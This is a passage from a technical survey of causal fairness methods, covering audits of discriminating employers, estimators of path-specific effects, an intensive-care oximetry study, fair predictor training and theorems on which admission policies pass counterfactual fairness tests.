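*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) applies this idea to fairness by deriving bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects for a given strength of hidden confounding. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system exceeds a permitted unfairness of 0.05. As the assumed confounding rises from 0 to 1.5 on the chosen scale, the lower confidence limit for unfairness stays above that threshold and ends at about 0.21. The conclusion that the system exceeds the threshold therefore holds over that range, but someone still has to judge whether 1.5 represents strong confounding. The method in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) doesn't require an assumed strength, but it needs records from both before and after the treatment in question became available.

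### Catching one employer

Experiments with fictitious CVs remove confounding by assigning names at random. Most send a few applications to each of thousands of jobs and report an average gap in reply rates, which is little use to a regulator choosing which firm to investigate. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) shows that the pattern of replies also contains evidence about individual employers.

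Suppose researchers send each job two applications with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, and look only at jobs that call back exactly two. An employer that ignores race is equally likely to pick any of the six possible pairs, so it picks one applicant of each race with probability 2/3 and both white applicants with probability 1/6. Now suppose, with invented figures, that half of these employers picked one of each and a third picked both white applicants. If a share n of the employers ignore race, those who ignore race and picked one of each make up 2n/3 of the total. This cannot exceed 1/2, so n is at most 3/4 and at least a quarter of the employers discriminate. Employers who ignore race and picked both white applicants make up at most 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8 of the total. That is 3/8 of the third who picked that pair, so at least 5/8 of them discriminate.

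A sharper version of this reasoning, applied to data from a recent experiment, shows that at least 85% of the jobs that called both white applicants and neither Black applicant discriminate by race. Kline and Walters estimate that only 17% of employers in that experiment discriminate by race, but some of those discriminate heavily. They calculate that a regulator who sent ten applications to each job could detect 7 to 10% of the discriminating jobs while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others.

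The method assumes that an employer's replies are independent, which is false if the employer calls the first good applicant and stops reading. It detects an employer's tendency to treat races differently, which is what a regulator needs. But a plaintiff has to show that this tendency decided her own case, and the data cannot show that because the employer never saw her application under another name.

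### Rerunning a program

When a program makes the decisions, an auditor can run a woman's application through it, change the entry for sex and run it again. This gives D(0, M(0)) and D(1, M(0)) for the same person, and the difference is her direct effect. The auditor needs neither the mediation formula nor an assumption of cross-world independence, because her actual training is already in the file. The same test would immediately expose the firm that matched training to temperament, if that firm used a program and its files recorded temperament.

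If a language model draws its answers at random, an auditor needs to run each file many times under each name. A single run under each name proves little, because the answer might have changed even if the name had stayed the same. Many runs show how the probability of a favourable answer changes with the name. Repeating the test takes little effort with a model, whereas Kline and Walters note that hundreds of applications would overwhelm a human employer.

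Before altering CVs for an audit, the auditor has to decide which details to change. A CV may reveal sex through a first name, a pronoun or a women's college, and a name can suggest class as well as race. Changing the name but not the college measures only the effect of the name. Whether to treat the college as part of the attribute or as part of the applicant's history is a decision about the causal model.

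An auditor cannot learn from a hiring program's code how much training a rejected woman would have had if she had been a man. Suppose she has three years of training. The auditor can run the program for a man with her age and interview result, trying every possible amount of training, and will find that the firm hires him if he has at least four years. But to find out whether she would have had at least four years as a man, the auditor would have to repeat her schooling, which is impossible.

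### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid thought that questions of this last kind have no place in science. In *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), he objected to treating the outcome a person would have had under another treatment as a fixed fact about that person. Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so no data can show how they are related, and he called assumptions about the relation metaphysical. He accepted average effects, which compare what happens under one treatment with what happens under another. On this view, no evidence can distinguish the original training equation from the reversed one, and the rejected applicant's question about her life as a man has no testable answer.

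Pearl replied that counterfactuals have empirical content when the mechanism behind them persists. Someone who has measured the current through a resistor and the voltage across it can say what the voltage would have been at a different current, and can test the claim by changing the current, because the resistance stays the same. A program also stays the same and can be rerun with a different input, so Dawid's objection hardly applies to direct effects on its decisions. Pearl's reply helps much less with effects that run through a person's childhood, which can't be rerun.

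A second reply is that data can limit the range of possible individual effects even when they can't determine them exactly. The lower bound on the share of decisions that would change if the protected attribute were different holds however the two outcomes are related. If the causal graph is correct, the bounds alone are enough to give the woman over forty with one year of training a case.

Wu and Wang use fixed individual outcomes as a working assumption. They accept that the assumptions needed to recover these outcomes are untestable, and recommend reporting ranges where those assumptions are in doubt. They also point out that an average does not answer questions about attribution. The rejected applicant is asking such a question. If her lawyer argues that she would have had a fourth year of training as a man, the evidence has to come from people who know how schools treated girls with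 her record, and the other side can dispute it.

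## Estimating the effects and training fair predictors

Even when an effect is identified, analysts have to estimate it by fitting statistical models to a sample of data, and these models can be wrong. Auditors need an estimate that stays accurate despite some of these errors. Developers need one too, because they have to measure an unfair effect before they can remove it from a predictor.

### Three estimators of a direct effect

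Suppose another invented firm classes its applicants' training as basic or advanced. Half the applicants are men, and nothing confounds sex or training.

| | Share with advanced training | Hired with basic training | Hired with advanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Men | 60% | 20% | 60% |

The plug-in estimator puts fitted models into the mediation formula. Men's hiring rate is 10 points higher than women's among applicants with basic training and 20 points higher among those with advanced training. Among women, 80% have basic training and 20% have advanced training, so the average direct effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. The estimator requires correct models of both hiring and training. Here each model is a small table of rates, but with dozens of variables the analyst would need regressions.

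The weighting estimator reweights the men so that their training matches the women's. Each man with basic training gets a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each man with advanced training gets a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. Out of 100 men, the firm hires 8 of the 40 with basic training and 36 of the 60 with advanced training. The men's weighted hiring rate is therefore 2 × 8 + 36/3 = 28%, which is 12 percentage points above the women's 16%. This method requires a correct model of training instead of hiring and, if there are confounders, a correct model of how sex varies with them. Unusual applicants can receive very large weights, so a few records may dominate the estimate.

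A multiply robust estimator uses the weights to correct the plug-in estimate. Suppose the analyst wrongly assumes that training makes no difference to men and predicts their overall rate, 44%, for every man. The plug-in estimate is then 44 − 16 = 28 points. But men with basic training do 24 points worse than predicted, and men with advanced training do 16 points better. The weighted average of these errors is 0.4 × 2 × (−24) + 0.6 × 1/3 × 16 = −16 points, and adding it brings the estimate back to 12 points.

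Nabi and Shpitser use a "triply robust" estimator of this kind. With enough data, it is accurate if any two of its three models (of the decision, the mediator and the protected attribute) are correct. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) gives similar estimators for sets of paths through two mediators. This robustness doesn't extend to errors in the causal graph. If the graph leaves out a common cause of training and hiring, all three estimators can give the same wrong number.

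### An audit of intensive care

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen through the skin. It tends to read too high for patients with dark skin, so it can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines how this error affects who receives invasive ventilation and for how long. The study used 37,222 admissions from hospitals across the United States (the eICU database) and 4,897 from one Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV). Every stay lasted at least a day and included an oximeter reading followed within five minutes by a more accurate measurement from arterial blood.

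Race can affect ventilation in their graph through the oxygen measurements (V), through other laboratory results and vital signs (W), or directly. With 1 for Black and 0 for white patients, the effect through the oxygen measurements is

E[D(1)] − E[D(1, V(0, W(1)))]

The first term is the average treatment if every patient were Black. The second differs only in the oxygen measurements, which are replaced with those of a white patient with the same other results. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and earlier illness, and used a robust estimator. They rescaled its weights to average one so that a few extreme values would not dominate. The table gives their estimates with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean more frequent or longer ventilation for Black patients.

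| | Hospitals across the US | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ventilation, in percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Length of ventilation, in hours | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The oxygen measurements had little effect on who received ventilation, perhaps because clinicians also looked at other signs, but they were associated with longer treatment for Black patients. Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out the other results, as an earlier study had, could exaggerate the effect on ventilation rates or reverse its direction.

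The estimates combine the device's error with real differences in patients' oxygen, because V includes the arterial measurement as well as the oximeter reading. The intervals are surprisingly narrow for a few thousand admissions. They may describe the precision of an average over the study's 500 resamples rather than the spread of the estimates. They also don't account for possible errors in the graph, and a hidden common cause of V and W would leave the effect unidentified.

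The averages also hide opposite effects. In the national data, the effect for Black patients was a higher chance of ventilation at very low oximeter readings and a lower chance at somewhat higher readings that overstated their true oxygen level by 10 to 20 points. In both databases, the effect on the duration of ventilation was large for patients with a reassuring reading of 90 to 95% that was 10 to 20 points too high.

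### Training in a "fair world"

Nabi and Shpitser remove an unfair average effect while they fit the predictor. Their method has four steps.

1. **Set the limits.** Choose the impermissible paths and the largest and smallest effect to tolerate along them.
2. **Model the data.** Write down a statistical model with adjustable parameters and choose an estimator of the effect.
3. **Fit under the constraint.** Among the parameters that keep the estimated effect within the limits, find those that make the recorded data most probable. The result approximates what Nabi and Shpitser call the "fair world", the distribution closest to the real one in which the effect is tolerable.
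4. **Map new cases.** Predict each new person's outcome as it would be in the fair world.

The last step is necessary because new applicants come from the real world. Suppose the impermissible path runs through training, and women in the fair world get as much training as men. A woman's file still records her real-world training, so a model that used this number unadjusted would bring the disadvantage back. Nobody knows how much training she would have had in the fair world, so Nabi and Shpitser keep only the entries whose distribution is the same in both worlds, such as age, and average over the rest.

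Averaging discards a lot of information, as their analysis of the Adult dataset shows. The dataset contains 48,842 records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They treated the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. Without a constraint, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times as high if her sex were changed to male and her marital status to what it would be for a man. Holding this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 cut accuracy from 82% to 72%. But the constrained predictor used only sex and baseline traits such as age and nationality, while the unconstrained one also used education, occupation and working hours, so some of the lost accuracy must come from the missing information rather than from the fairness constraint.

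A predictor can also remain unfair if the constraint is applied to a wrong estimate of the effect. In a simulation with a true direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used a wrong outcome model, which gave an estimate of 2.7. After they constrained this estimate to within 0.5 of zero, the triply robust estimator still gave an effect of 3.07.

### The COMPAS analysis of 2018

Nabi and Shpitser also applied the method to COMPAS data on Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They predicted reoffending within two years, treating the effect of race through prior convictions as fair and its direct effect as unfair. Without a constraint, a white defendant's predicted odds of reoffending would have been 1.3 times as high had he been Black with the same prior record.

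The unconstrained predictor was right for 67.8% of defendants in the test set. Holding the odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered this to 66.4%, while dropping race lowered it to 64.0%. The constraint reduced accuracy much less here than in the Adult data. This is probably in part because the estimator needed no model of prior convictions, so under Nabi and Shpitser's rule these could stay in the data. The paper gives no margins of error, so the difference between 66.4% and 64.0% is only weak evidence that the constrained predictor is more accurate than the one without race.

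They also wanted to test the vendor's own risk score but had neither its formula nor all its inputs. They therefore approximated it by predicting high and low scores from prior convictions, age and gender. This gave an odds ratio of 2.1 for a high-risk label, and they concluded that the vendor's model was "severely discriminatory". However, the vendor did not use race as an input, so any such effect must run through inputs missing from the graph, such as a defendant's family history or social status. The odds ratio does not show whether those routes are unfair.

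### Cheaper corrections and who bears them

*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) simplified the fitting by rewriting the predictor so that the unfair effect is a single coefficient, which the developer sets to zero. This works if the direct path is among the unfair ones. The paper also trained on the new applicants' files together with the old records and allowed the fair world to contain a different mix of baseline traits, so the predictor could use the whole file.

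In their simulation, the mean squared error was 0.999 without a constraint and 3.497 with the 2018 method. Rewriting the predictor reduced the error only to 3.377, but changing the mix of traits reduced it to 1.166. But with this change, the average effect is close to zero in the fair world's mix of people and not necessarily among real applicants. Suppose a predictor favours older men by ten points and younger women by ten points. In a world with equal numbers of older and younger people, the average effect would be zero without any change to the predictions, even if most real applicants were older.

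Nabi and Benkeser found an exact formula for the most accurate predictor with no unfair average effect, again assuming that the direct path is unfair. For squared error it is

fair prediction = original prediction − θ × h / (average of h²)

Here θ is the unfair effect, and h measures how much changing the prediction for a given kind of person would change that effect. When only the direct path is unfair, h for a man is his weight, as described earlier, divided by the share of men among applicants with his baseline traits. For a woman, h is −1 divided by the share of women among applicants with her baseline traits.

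Suppose the firm with basic and advanced training builds a program to predict its hiring decisions. Then h is 4 for men with basic training, 2/3 for men with advanced training and −2 for all women. The average of h² is 0.2 × 16 + 0.3 × 4/9 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.33. Since θ is 0.12, each prediction changes by −(0.12/5.33)h = −0.0225h.

| | Original prediction | Fair prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Women, basic training | 10% | 14.5% |
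| Women, advanced training | 40% | 44.5% |
| Men, basic training | 20% | 11% |
| Men, advanced training | 60% | 58.5% |

The direct effect is now 0.8 × (11 − 14.5) + 0.2 × (58.5 − 44.5) = 0. Men with basic training have lost nine points and are 3.5 points behind women with the same training. Men with advanced training have lost 1.5 points and are still 14 points ahead. The correction falls mainly on men with basic training because they are uncommon among men but have the same training as most women, so changing their predictions strongly affects the average. Nabi and Benkeser warn that such corrections will affect some groups much more than others, and suggest considering constraints that hold within groups.

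Their work also complicates the choice of estimator, because robustness to a bad outcome model helps when auditing past decisions but can hurt when correcting the model itself. Suppose the program wrongly predicts 44% for every man. Its own direct effect is then 28 points, although the effect in the firm's decisions is 12. The multiply robust estimator corrects for the program's mistakes and gives 12, and subtracting 12 leaves the program with an effect of 16. The plug-in estimator gives 28, so subtracting its estimate removes the whole effect. Similarly, in Nabi and Benkeser's simulations with a wrong outcome model, the plug-in estimator still brought the effect close to zero in large samples, whereas the weighting estimator did not and the multiply robust one appeared not to.

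### Inferring what the attribute did not cause

All these methods constrain an average. To make predictions fair for individuals, Kusner and colleagues infer each person's unobserved factors, U. Their algorithm takes a causal model as given and draws several plausible values of U for each person in the training data. It copies the person's record once for each value, then fits a predictor to the copies using only U and variables that the protected attribute A does not cause. For a new person, it averages the predictions over the plausible values of U.

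Kusner and colleagues tested the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from undergraduate grades and scores on the law school entrance exam. Of the two fair predictors, Fair K makes the Level 2 assumption that unobserved knowledge affects all three measures, while Fair Add uses the Level 3 residuals of undergraduate grades and exam scores. The errors below are root mean squared errors on the fifth of the data they set aside for testing.

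| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, exam scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades and exam scores | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of grades and exam scores | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5 to 6% larger than the full predictor's. Some of this increase is intended, because Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex also affect first-year grades. A predictor that leaves out this influence will match the recorded grades less well even if it measures knowledge perfectly.

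The evidence on fairness is weaker. Kusner and colleagues assumed that the knowledge model was true, used it to simulate data for each student under their actual and alternative race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the full predictor's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware predictor's. Changing sex made little difference because sex had little effect on grades and exam scores in the fitted model. However, the model also assumes that knowledge is independent of race and sex. If poorer schools had left Black students with less knowledge, Fair K's predictions would reflect that disadvantage, and this check could not detect it.

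### Correcting the file instead of discarding it

Chiappa and Gillam extend the idea to cases where only some paths are unfair. They object to averaging over everything downstream of an unfair path, because a person's mediators also contain fair information about that person. Their method infers the personal part of each mediator, then recomputes the mediator with A set to a baseline value along only the unfair arrows.

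Take the construction agency, where sex may affect the score through the strength test but not directly or through the number of children at home. Suppose each applicant's children and test result also include a personal amount:

M = 2 − A + e₁

W = 40 + 10A − M + e₂

Score = W − 3M + 4A

A woman with three children and a test result of 45 has e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 8, and her score is 36. With men as the baseline, her corrected number of children is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The direct arrow from sex to strength is fair, so its term stays at 0, and her corrected test result is 40 + 0 − 2 + 8 = 46. Her corrected score is 46 − 6 + 4 = 44.

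She still gets credit for being unusually strong, which averaging would have removed. The agency also still deducts points for her children. The correction removes only the effect of sex on how many she has, so a man with two children loses the same six points.

This calculation assumes that the effects of sex and personal factors add together. If being a man halved the number of children at home instead of reducing it by one, a woman with four would have had two as a man, not three. For non-linear models, Chiappa and Gillam infer the personal factors with deep learning, but Nabi and colleagues reply that the necessary assumptions about hidden variables are often hard to verify.

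### Limiting how many people are treated unfairly

Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, try to protect individuals without assuming particular equations. They define the probability of individual unfairness as the share of people whose decision would change if A changed along the unfair paths. Let p₀ be the acceptance rate with A set to 0 on every path, and p₁ the rate with A set to 1 on the unfair paths only. The data do not identify this share, but it can never exceed

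2[p₁(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p₁)]

The expression in square brackets is the share if the two decisions were independent. To prove the bound, let s = p₀ + p₁. The share is at most the smaller of s and 2 − s, by the same limits as for decisions that flip. The larger of the two is at least 1, so the share is also at most their product, s(2 − s) = 2s − s². Since s² is at least 4p₀p₁, the share is at most 2s − 4p₀p₁, which is the bound.

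Chikahara and colleagues estimate the two rates by weighting and add the bound to the training objective as a penalty. They report that this makes predictions much fairer for individuals than existing methods do, with a slight loss of accuracy.

The guarantee is weak unless the bound is small, which requires the program to accept almost everyone or almost nobody. The bound is 19% if both rates are 5%, but 96% if both are 40%, even for a program that ignores A and treats no one unfairly. Chikahara and colleagues concede that their condition may be too strict. If a firm hires a substantial share of its applicants, a strong penalty pushes the program towards giving everyone the same answer, while a weak one guarantees very little.

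### Learning from artificial worlds

*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for the user to supply a causal graph. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on about 1.5 million randomly generated causal models. Each model produced a dataset in which a protected attribute affected the outcome. The researchers then cut the arrows leaving the attribute and generated the outcomes again. The transformer learned to predict these fair outcomes from the biased data. The user supplies a new dataset and marks the protected attribute, and the transformer makes predictions without further training.

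Robertson and colleagues compared FairPFN on 600 artificial datasets with several other methods, some of which had access to the true causal quantities. In 40% of the datasets, no other method beat FairPFN on fairness and accuracy together. On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of the attribute on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01. Changing the attribute changed individual predictions by less than 0.05 in the law school data and by up to about 0.2 in the Adult data. Like the check by Kusner and colleagues, these checks on real data depend on assumed causal graphs.

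FairPFN still relies on causal assumptions, which now come from the artificial models used in training. If several causal models fit the data equally well, it cannot identify the true one. It handles only one binary attribute, removes only the total effect, and was less reliable on datasets with fewer than 250 records. It also assumes that nothing confounds the attribute. When Robertson and colleagues broke this assumption, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. It would therefore be a poor choice for the first invented firm, where the recruitment channel links sex and age.

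### Choosing among the methods

An auditor can check a guarantee about an average effect by estimating the effect again on next year's decisions, as long as the causal graph still holds. The auditor can check the bound from Chikahara and colleagues in the same way, because it depends only on two rates. Methods that infer personal factors offer each person a stronger guarantee, but an auditor cannot use new records to confirm that the inferred factors are correct.

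| Method | What it limits | For whom | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained likelihood, Nabi and Shpitser | Average effect along unfair paths | The population of the fair world | The graph, and the models that the estimator uses |
| Exact correction, Nabi and Benkeser | Average effect along unfair paths | The actual population | The graph, correct weights, and an estimate of the predictor's own effect |
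| Inferred factors, Kusner and colleagues | Total effect | Each person, if the file determines their unobserved factors | The full causal model, including the unobserved factors |
| Corrected variables, Chiappa and Gillam | Effect along unfair paths | Each person, if the file determines their personal factors | The equations for the corrected variables and the outcome |
| Penalty on the bound, Chikahara and colleagues | Share of people affected along unfair paths | The population, without showing who is affected | The graph, and correct weights for the two rates |
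| FairPFN, Robertson and colleagues | Total effect, with no formal guarantee | Groups and individuals, in tests | One unconfounded binary attribute, and data resembling the artificial models |

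## Which decision policies pass each test

A college with a fair predictor must still decide whom to admit, usually with fewer places than applicants. Suppose that A, the applicant's group, and U are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The applicant's test score is X = A + U. An applicant with U = 0 would score 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, while one with U = 1 would score 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. Of 400 applicants, 100 have each combination of A and U, so 100 score 0, 200 score 1 and 100 score 2.

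The table applies three tests to four admission policies.

| Policy | Same score, same decision | Zero average effect of A | Zero effect on each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark: admit if X is at least 1 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Adjusted score: admit if U = 1 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Extremes only: admit unless X = 1 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Lottery: an even chance for everyone | Passes | Passes | Passes |

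The pass mark admits half of group 0 and all of group 1, so the average effect of A is 50 percentage points. The adjusted-score policy admits half of each group, and nobody's result depends on A. But among the 200 applicants who scored 1, it admits those in group 0 and rejects those in group 1. The extremes-only policy also admits half of each group, but changing A would reverse every decision, as in the earlier coin example. It admits people with U = 0 only if they are in group 0, and people with U = 1 only if they are in group 1. The lottery passes every test if an equal chance counts as an equal decision.

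*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who scored 59 on an admissions test and would have scored 50 as a man. The first test compares her with a man who scored 59, and the last compares her with the man she would have been, who would have scored 50.

In the coin example, only a lottery can satisfy both. A policy that treats equal scores equally has three admission chances, d(0), d(1) and d(2). The protected attribute has no effect on people with U = 0 only if d(0) = d(1), and no effect on people with U = 1 only if d(1) = d(2), so all three chances must be equal. A zero average effect requires only d(0) = d(2). The extremes-only policy passes that test because d(1) can take any value.

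The records are not enough to confirm the equation behind the last column, as with the reversed training rule. If members of group 1 scored 2 − U, the records would look the same, but A would make no difference to anyone under the extremes-only policy. If a college then tried to select on U by admitting scores of 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, changing A would reverse every decision.

### Graduates and places

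Suppose 20% of students with a score of 0 would graduate, 50% of those with a score of 1, and 80% of those with a score of 2. When a policy would admit too many people, the college chooses among them by lottery.

| Policy | Graduation rate, 200 places | Places for group 0 | Graduation rate, 100 places | Places for group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 65% | 50 | 80% | 0 |
| Adjusted score | 65% | 100 | 65% | 50 |
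| Extremes only | 50% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Lottery | 50% | 100 | 50% | 50 |

With 200 places, the college can satisfy individual fairness without reducing the expected number of graduates. After admitting everyone who scored 2, it has 100 places left for the 200 applicants who scored 1, all of whom have the same chance of graduating. The adjusted-score policy gives all 100 places to group 0.

With 100 places, the highest graduation rate comes from admitting only people who scored 2, all of whom are in group 1. An individually fair policy has to give people with U = 1 the same chance of admission in both groups, so half the places go to people who scored 1, and the graduation rate falls to 65%. Requiring only a zero average effect would not raise the rate, because the college would still have to admit 50 people from each group, and nobody in group 0 scored above 1. If the college also had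 to treat equal scores equally, its graduation rate would be 50% whatever value it chose for d(1), because it would have to admit as many people who scored 0 as people who scored 2.

### If the path through the score is permissible

If the college persuades a court that the test measures preparation, and that A may therefore affect the decision through the score, only the direct path from A to the decision counts. The court then changes A while holding the score fixed. The pass mark satisfies this fairness test, as does admitting the highest scorers first, and the college can reach its 80% graduation rate without admitting anyone from group 0.

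The adjusted-score policy fails the path-specific test because the college calculates U as X − A, which uses A directly. The college admits a group 0 applicant who scored 1, but would reject her if she were in group 1 with the same score. For her, the direct effect of being in group 1 is −1 and the effect through the score is +1, so the two cancel. Silva describes the same kind of cancellation in a predictor equal to X − A. A college that could observe U without using A would pass both the individual test and the path-specific test.

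The extremes-only policy also passes, although it is an indefensible way to reward preparation. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) proposes a further requirement for predictions that would exclude such cases: along a permissible path, A should affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome. Here, being in group 1 raises the average chance of graduating from 35% to 65%, entirely through the score. Predictions of 20%, 50% and 80% reproduce this 30-point effect. Predictions of 0%, 50% and 100% would increase it to 50 points, and the college could not justify the extra 20 points on the grounds that the path is permissible.

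A college with an affirmative action programme might make the opposite choice, allowing direct use of A but treating the path through the score as unfair. The test then keeps A at its actual value and changes only the score. In group 0, people with U = 0 must have the same chance of admission with a score of 0 or 1, and people with U = 1 must have the same chance with a score of 1 or 2. The same reasoning applies to group 1. Only a separate lottery for each group passes. The adjusted-score policy fails again because the test changes the score without changing the adjustment meant to offset it.

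### The domination theorem

In the coin example, the college can lose graduates by being fair, but it gains places for group 0. Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that a fair policy usually does worse on both counts than some other policy. They sort causal definitions of fairness into two families. One limits the effect of a protected attribute on decisions, and includes counterfactual fairness and its path-specific versions. The other compares groups according to what admission would do for people:

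- **Counterfactual predictive parity.** Among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted.
- **Counterfactual equalised odds.** Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of each group, and likewise among those who would not.
- **Conditional principal fairness.** The college admits the same share of each group among applicants who are alike in chosen traits and in whether they would graduate with and without admission.

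The theorem concerns a set of decision-makers who value both merit and diversity. In the main example, each values an applicant at her chance of graduating if admitted, plus a bonus λ if she belongs to an underrepresented group. They disagree about the size of λ, which can be zero, but agree on how to rank applicants within a group. One policy strongly dominates another if it admits no more applicants than the college has places for and every decision-maker prefers it.

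Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalised odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness has an alternative that strongly dominates it. The result also covers counterfactual fairness, which is a special case of path-specific fairness.

1. **An undominated policy has a threshold in each group.** If the college rejects a strong applicant and admits a weaker one from the same group, swapping them pleases every decision-maker and leaves the numbers from each group unchanged.
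2. **Thresholds cannot satisfy many conditions.** With two groups, the college has two thresholds to set. The number of places and one fairness condition are enough to fix both. A second condition, for another kind of applicant, would hold only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicant pool would break it.

Research on non-causal fairness had already studied thresholds that differ by group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes earlier proofs that these thresholds give the best policies under demographic parity, and extends the result to decision-makers who want only partial fairness.

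The second idea also shows which tests the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem requires the path-specific condition to hold separately for at least two kinds of applicant found in every group. A zero average effect over the whole population is a single condition, which a policy can meet by setting a separate threshold for each group. For example, in a model without confounding, a college that admits the top half of each group satisfies this test, and its policy is undominated if the underrepresented group has lower scores. Policies that satisfy counterfactual predictive parity can also be undominated, though Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that they are dominated for one common family of distributions in which the underrepresented group has lower average graduation chances.

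The theorem also assumes that applicants' values to the college vary continuously, without large groups of ties. The coin example breaks this assumption, and its adjusted-score policy is undominated with either number of places. "Almost every" is used here in its mathematical sense, meaning that exceptions are as rare as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

### Why a lottery may be the only fair policy

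A second theorem from the paper gives conditions under which counterfactual fairness forces a college to hold a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of admission. The kind of applicant with the highest chance must have a chance equal to the average chance over all the scores she might have had in the other group. None of those chances can be higher than hers, so they must all equal hers. If she might have had any score at all in the other group, everyone in that group has the same chance as she does. The same argument in the opposite direction extends this to her own group.

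If the college also recorded a trait that race does not affect, such as age, it could admit people by age but still could not use their test scores.

The argument fails if changing groups shifts every score by the same known amount. A college can then use thresholds that differ by that amount. The adjusted-score policy does this, with a threshold of 1 for group 0 and 2 for group 1. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways.

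They are probably right, but the result also depends on requiring exact equality. Suppose one person in a thousand would have had the other value of U in the other group. Someone with U = 1 whom the adjusted-score policy admits would have a 99.9% chance of admission in the other group, so the policy fails and only a lottery passes. A college that tolerated differences of a tenth of a percentage point could keep the policy. The theorem is more troubling when scores depend heavily on chance, because the differences are then too large to ignore.

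The paper's simulation has 100,000 imaginary applicants, a third of them in the underrepresented group. This group has fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers both its preparation for college and its test scores. Scores also contain random noise. The college sees only race and test score, and has places for half the applicants. It sets λ at 1/4, which means it values membership of the group as much as a 25-percentage-point higher chance of graduating.

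For every definition in both families, Nilforoshan and colleagues found a policy that admitted more students from the underrepresented group and produced more graduates than the best fair policy. Under counterfactual fairness, the best fair policy was a lottery that would admit about 16,700 people from that group. Taking the top half of each group would admit the same number and produce more graduates. Lowering the threshold slightly for the underrepresented group and raising it for the other group would then admit more underrepresented students while keeping most of the extra graduates.

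The paper reports the same lottery when only the path through educational opportunity and test scores is considered unfair. But its definition keeps race at its actual value on the direct path, so separate lotteries with different odds for each group would also pass, as in the coin example.

### Whether domination is the right standard

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, had made a similar argument about non-causal definitions. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex overestimates women's risk and can lead to harsher treatment. They recommended estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and usually applying one threshold to everyone. They allowed different thresholds where, for example, a diverse student body benefits all students.

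Both papers judge a fairness rule by its results. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) contrasts this view with one on which following the rule itself makes a decision ethical, and considers both defensible in principle. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, describe a designer who takes the second approach, first committing to a non-discriminatory algorithm and then choosing the most accurate one available. Such a designer could accept the theorem and also accept that the commitment means fewer graduates.

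The theorem's unanimity also depends on who is in the set of decision-makers. None of them cares whether an applicant would have received the same decision in the other group. Adding someone who does care could end the unanimity, because that person might prefer the fair policy.

This reply is a better defense of the adjusted-score policy than of a lottery. A college can tell a rejected applicant in group 1 that someone like her in group 0 would have had a lower score. It can offer a much weaker justification to a strong applicant who lost her place by lottery to a weaker applicant from her own group. Equal treatment of the groups explains that decision only because the college cannot pass a counterfactual test without the lottery.

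Silva's note distinguishes predictions from decisions, which also bears on the theorem, though he is discussing counterfactual fairness in general. A predictor assesses applicants one at a time, whereas an admissions office has to allocate limited places and may have other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from a certain background. He would let the office use a fair prediction alongside these aims, perhaps after screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction. This avoids a forced lottery, but the final decisions may then depend on A, and somebody has to justify how they do.

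He also argues that the outcome itself may be unfair. In the coin example, people with U = 1 graduate at a rate of 50% in group 0 and 80% in group 1, and this gap is the only reason fairness results in 15 fewer graduates per 100 places. If students in group 0 fail because they have less money or support, the college could reduce this loss by helping them graduate.

### Finding the best policy under path constraints

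*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) extends the earlier "fair world" method from predictions to decisions. Its main example is a child-abuse hotline, where staff decide after each call whether to send a caseworker. Race may affect this decision directly or through facts about the family that help to predict abuse. Race may also affect later outcomes, such as whether the authorities separate the child from the family. The example treats the effects of race through those predictive facts as fair and all its other effects as unfair.

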